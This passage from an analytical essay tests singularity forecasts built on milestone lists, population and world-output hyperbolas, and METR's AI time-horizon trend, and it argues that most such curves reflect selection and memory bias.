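A milestone from two billion years ago fits an end date of 2129 about as well as 2029, because a century is negligible at that distance. The date therefore depends on the last few entries. We can check how well they agree by taking Korotayev's 2.054 as given and calculating the end date that each gap implies by itself.

| Gap in Modis's list | Length in years | End date implied |
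|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy and Buddha to the fall of Rome | 997 | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome to the Renaissance | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution to modern physics and cars | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics and cars to DNA and the transistor | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor to the Internet | 45 | 2042 |

The date 2029 is a compromise between figures like these, so it is uncertain by years and probably by decades. Panov's own method gave 2004 for the list from which Korotayev got 2027.

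The end date also tends to be near for a simple reason. When *r* is one half, the gap between the last milestone and the end date equals the gap between the last two milestones. If the last two entries are 1950 and 1995, the end date is 2040. Anyone who ends a list with something from living memory will therefore get an end date in the near future, as several people have.

| Author | Year of the work | End date |
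|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | 1921, or 2025 by another calculation |
| Sergey Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 |
| Panov | 2005 | 2004 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2006 | 2040 |
| Korotayev, from two lists | 2018 | 2027 and 2029 |

Grinchenko put his date in the past and, like Korotayev, took it for the start of a slowdown.

### How people remember the past

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber measures history in lifetimes of 80 years, counting back from 2040, his date for the convergence. Modern humans start spreading from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040. Agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64, Greek democracy at 32 and Chinese printing at 16, and the halving continues down to the World Wide Web at one half. He allows each date an error of about 10%.

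Then he gave his readers reasons to distrust the list. He was born in 1963, badly wanted to see the end point, and couldn't expect to live long past 2040, so he might be picking out patterns that suited him. He also suggested that a historian in 1525 could have found the same pattern. Printing reached the West around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation came about 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, they add up to 96 years, and history converges in 1540.

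He proposed that memory may work like this in general. People, and perhaps whole societies, give about the same amount of space to successive periods of the past, each twice as long as the one after it. The events of two to four lifetimes ago get about as much space as those of four to eight lifetimes ago. Any list based on such memories will show events speeding up towards the present, whoever writes it and whenever they live.

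Schmidhuber suggested that the pattern might come from how people remember history, but he didn't test this. Historians could, by comparing chronicles and encyclopaedias from different centuries. If books from 1700 show history speeding up towards 1700, the pattern comes from memory. If they show it speeding up towards our own time, that supports Korotayev. Adams's first date was only 12 years after he wrote, which slightly supports Schmidhuber's explanation.

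Human memory can't explain the spacing of older entries such as the Cambrian explosion, but the rock record has a similar bias toward recent times. Young rocks survive better than old ones, and geologists divide recent time more finely. The Archean eon lasted about 1.5 billion years, while the Quaternary period has lasted 2.6 million so far. Panov placed several of his revolutions at the starts of geological eras and periods, so he adopted their spacing too.

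Modis has also worried that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole exponential pattern. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) repeats a passage on this that he says he got into a 2012 book over its editor's vehement objections. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years. He now answers that the very greatest milestones probably survive in memory, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the last six, from the Renaissance onwards. People are indeed unlikely to have forgotten anything as big as the steam engine since 1500. But his reply doesn't address the greater danger that we overrate recent events.

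Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made a related objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, concluding that Kurzweil's chart would have looked the same at almost any time. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have shown a Singularity in 1800. Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found that the Singularity should already be imminent. By the spring of 2006, the extended line implied a major innovation about once a week, according to Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006).

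Kelly's mathematics is right for an exponential curve, which looks the same from every point along it, so the place where it seems to turn vertical moves with the observer. But a hyperbola has one fixed end date. If Modis's list accurately recorded an underlying law, a historian in 1800 with the same entries up to that time would have calculated a date well after 1800. Kelly's conclusion holds only if Franklin would have picked other events, with many more from the eighteenth century. He probably would have, which is Schmidhuber's point about memory.

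Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis can't be validly extended, and that his charts were meant only to show that paradigm shifts have sped up. This answers Drum's objection, but it also means that the chart, titled "Countdown to Singularity", gives no date for the Singularity. Kurzweil gets his date of 2045 by extending trends in computing along a linear time axis. The milestones then add only the claim that biology and technology belong to one long acceleration, and the spacing of the list could make that claim seem true even if it were false.

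### Checking the forecasts

Korotayev advises against extending his curve, but doing so gives dates that can soon be checked. Starting from the Internet in 1995, the next milestones fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027. The rate reaches about one a year in December 2026 and four a year by the middle of 2028, with each milestone on a par with the invention of agriculture.

Modis made two sets of forecasts from his own list. If the complexity that each milestone adds grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, new ones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The gaps roughly halve each time, so infinitely many more should have followed by about 2022. If the added complexity instead follows a bell-shaped curve, the next milestones are due in 2033 and 2078. Modis reported in the 2022 paper that none of the five milestones due by 2021 had appeared, and took this as evidence for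 the bell curve. For 2033 he suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, bioengineering and other fields.

Modis has since changed his count of milestones. In his 2025 paper, he treats AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dates it to 2023. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, keeps AI as the last of 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, and expects the next around 2050.

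On Modis's own terms, neither forecast was right. The new milestone came 28 years after the Internet, whereas the exponential had predicted 14 years and the bell curve 38. The bell curve was closer, and four other milestones that the exponential predicted are also missing. But Modis then fitted a new bell curve to a list that includes AI, the milestone the earlier curve had missed by ten years. This moved the forecast for the following milestone from 2078 to about 2050.

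The deeper problem is that Modis both makes the forecasts and decides what counts as a milestone. He dates an event from when society began to feel it strongly, which gives him a lot of freedom in choosing the date. If he had chosen smartphones and social media and dated them to 2009, the exponential's first forecast would have been exactly right. His 2023 entry, "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", does cover Facebook. A fair test would need judges who picked the milestones without knowing the forecasts.

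His new method also helps produce the spacing. He started with 128 events, including 25 that came from ChatGPT and that he then checked and edited. He sorted them into time bins that get steadily wider towards the past, and took the clusters as his milestones. Two events a century apart can count separately if they are recent, but would fall into one bin if they happened 100,000 years ago.

Modis concludes that complexity is at its peak and will soon decline. The last five gaps between milestones in his 2025 list are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. The gaps are still shrinking, so by his formula the decline has not begun. But the second and third gaps were each less than half as long as the one before, while the last two shrank by only about a fifth and a third. This hints at a slowdown, if one trusts the list. However, the peak follows from the bell-shaped curve he chose, and a single new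 milestone in the 2030s would overturn his conclusion.

S-curves have also failed with more reliable data. In his 2012 chapter, Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion, so his forecast implied a ceiling of around 25 billion. Apple released a processor with 57 billion in 2021.

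Schmidhuber made two dated forecasts. Breakthroughs in computing had come in 1623, around 1840, around 1935 and in 1990, each gap about half the last, so he expected a radical change by 2015. Schmidhuber (2007) put the next point of his longer series at around 2020, when many computers would have much more raw power than a human brain. Supercomputers had reached that level by the estimate Kurzweil uses for the brain, at most 10^16 calculations a second, since Japan's Fugaku managed over 4 × 10^17 in 2020. But Schmidhuber could have predicted that from the trend in chip speeds alone. The longer series supplied only the date, and a historian could just as easily choose the pandemic as the turning point of 2020.

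### When the population was due to become infinite

Milestones are a matter of opinion, but people can be counted. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had found that the world's population since the year 1 followed a hyperbola that reached infinity on that day. Korotayev uses a simpler version:

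population in millions = 215,000 / (2027 − year).

With it he gets an R² of 0.996 for the years 1000 to 1970.

| Year | Population from the simple formula | Actual population, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.7 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.8 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 2000 | 8.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 30.7 billion | 7.9 billion |

On 13 November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because people nearly everywhere began having fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had shown that a centuries-old pattern was bound to break, and it began to break about ten years after they published. As Korotayev points out, they never meant that the population could become infinite.

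This is a better test than any list of milestones can provide. The quantity was real and the formula fit it extremely well, but the formula failed more than 50 years before its end date, and the quantity neither exploded nor collapsed. We can infer from a hyperbola that something has to change before a certain date, but not what will change.

Unlike the milestone lists, the population curve also had a plausible cause. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that more people means more inventors, and that better technology in turn feeds more people, so growth accelerates. An earlier post on the blog that derived the logarithmic spacing contained a simple version of this idea, in which every billion people produce about two breakthroughs per century. Korotayev reports Alexey Fomin's finding that the population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next,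 and the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor.

If this is right, history really did speed up, but for a reason that doesn't apply to stars or cells. Kremer's loop may explain the acceleration since the spread of farming, and perhaps somewhat earlier. It can't explain why flowering plants followed mammals sooner than mammals followed the first animals, because there were no inventors then. The loop also depends on people having more children as they get richer. They have largely stopped doing so, which is why both Korotayev and Modis expect innovation to slow.

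### World output

In 1976 Rein Taagepera fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world output, the value of everything the world produces, and found that the curve became infinite in about 2005. Korotayev and his colleagues later got the same year from newer figures. World output grew at an ordinary rate through 2005, and in recent years it has grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years.

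Hanson offered a different description in 2000, finding that a few separate periods of steady exponential growth fit the record well. The hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15. The change to farming made growth nearly 300 times faster, and the change to industry made it 60 times faster. If a third change were similar, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson said that this "weakly" suggests a new mode within a century. Two changes are a very small sample, and his description gives no date for the next one. But it fits what happened in 2005 better than a hyperbola does, since it doesn't require growth to keep speeding up between changes.

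David Roodman (2020), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbola in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model allows for random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for infinite output instead of one, with a middle estimate of 2047. He took the result as a sign that the world economy might be unstable, and could collapse as well as explode, because he didn't believe in infinite output.

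Ben Garfinkel objected in the same year, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that the early figures are mostly guesses. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so researchers usually estimate the population from thin evidence and multiply it by a guess at income per person. Garfinkel also argued that the data don't clearly show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or was slow and steady until one great jump at the Industrial Revolution. If there was only one jump, there is no long-run law to extend into the future.

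Garfinkel's criticism is strong, but it leaves Roodman with a weaker argument that is still interesting. Kremer's loop broke because wealth stopped producing more people. If machines could do research as well as people, wealth could buy more machines, and the loop would resume. Some economists expect explosive growth from AI for this reason. Their case depends on what machines will be able to do and how cheaply, and we can't learn either from ancient economic data.

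### A curve that doesn't need the cosmos

There are better data on the abilities of machines. On 20 November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

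This trend has advantages over a list of milestones. METR gives models tasks and checks whether they succeed, so nobody has to decide whether the Internet matters as much as the Renaissance. The next round of tests will show whether the doubling has stopped. If it continues, models will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of a person's work, in roughly 22 months. The trend is also exponential, so it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

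METR's data also have limits. The tasks are mostly software, and being very good at year-long programming projects doesn't guarantee being able to run a factory. METR says progress is getting harder to measure as models match or beat the skilled people it tests them against. A few years of doubling is also a short record for forecasting decades ahead.

METR's finding is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly, and it supports a Singularity soon better than Kurzweil's chart does. It doesn't depend on Modis's list of milestones. Someone who accepted every point on Kurzweil's chart in 2005 still couldn't have worked out that AI time horizons would double every 3.6 months rather than every 36, because no step of the calculation from galaxies to the Internet involves a computer program. Chips, money, data and training methods explain the trend better, and it will last as long as companies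 can keep improving those.
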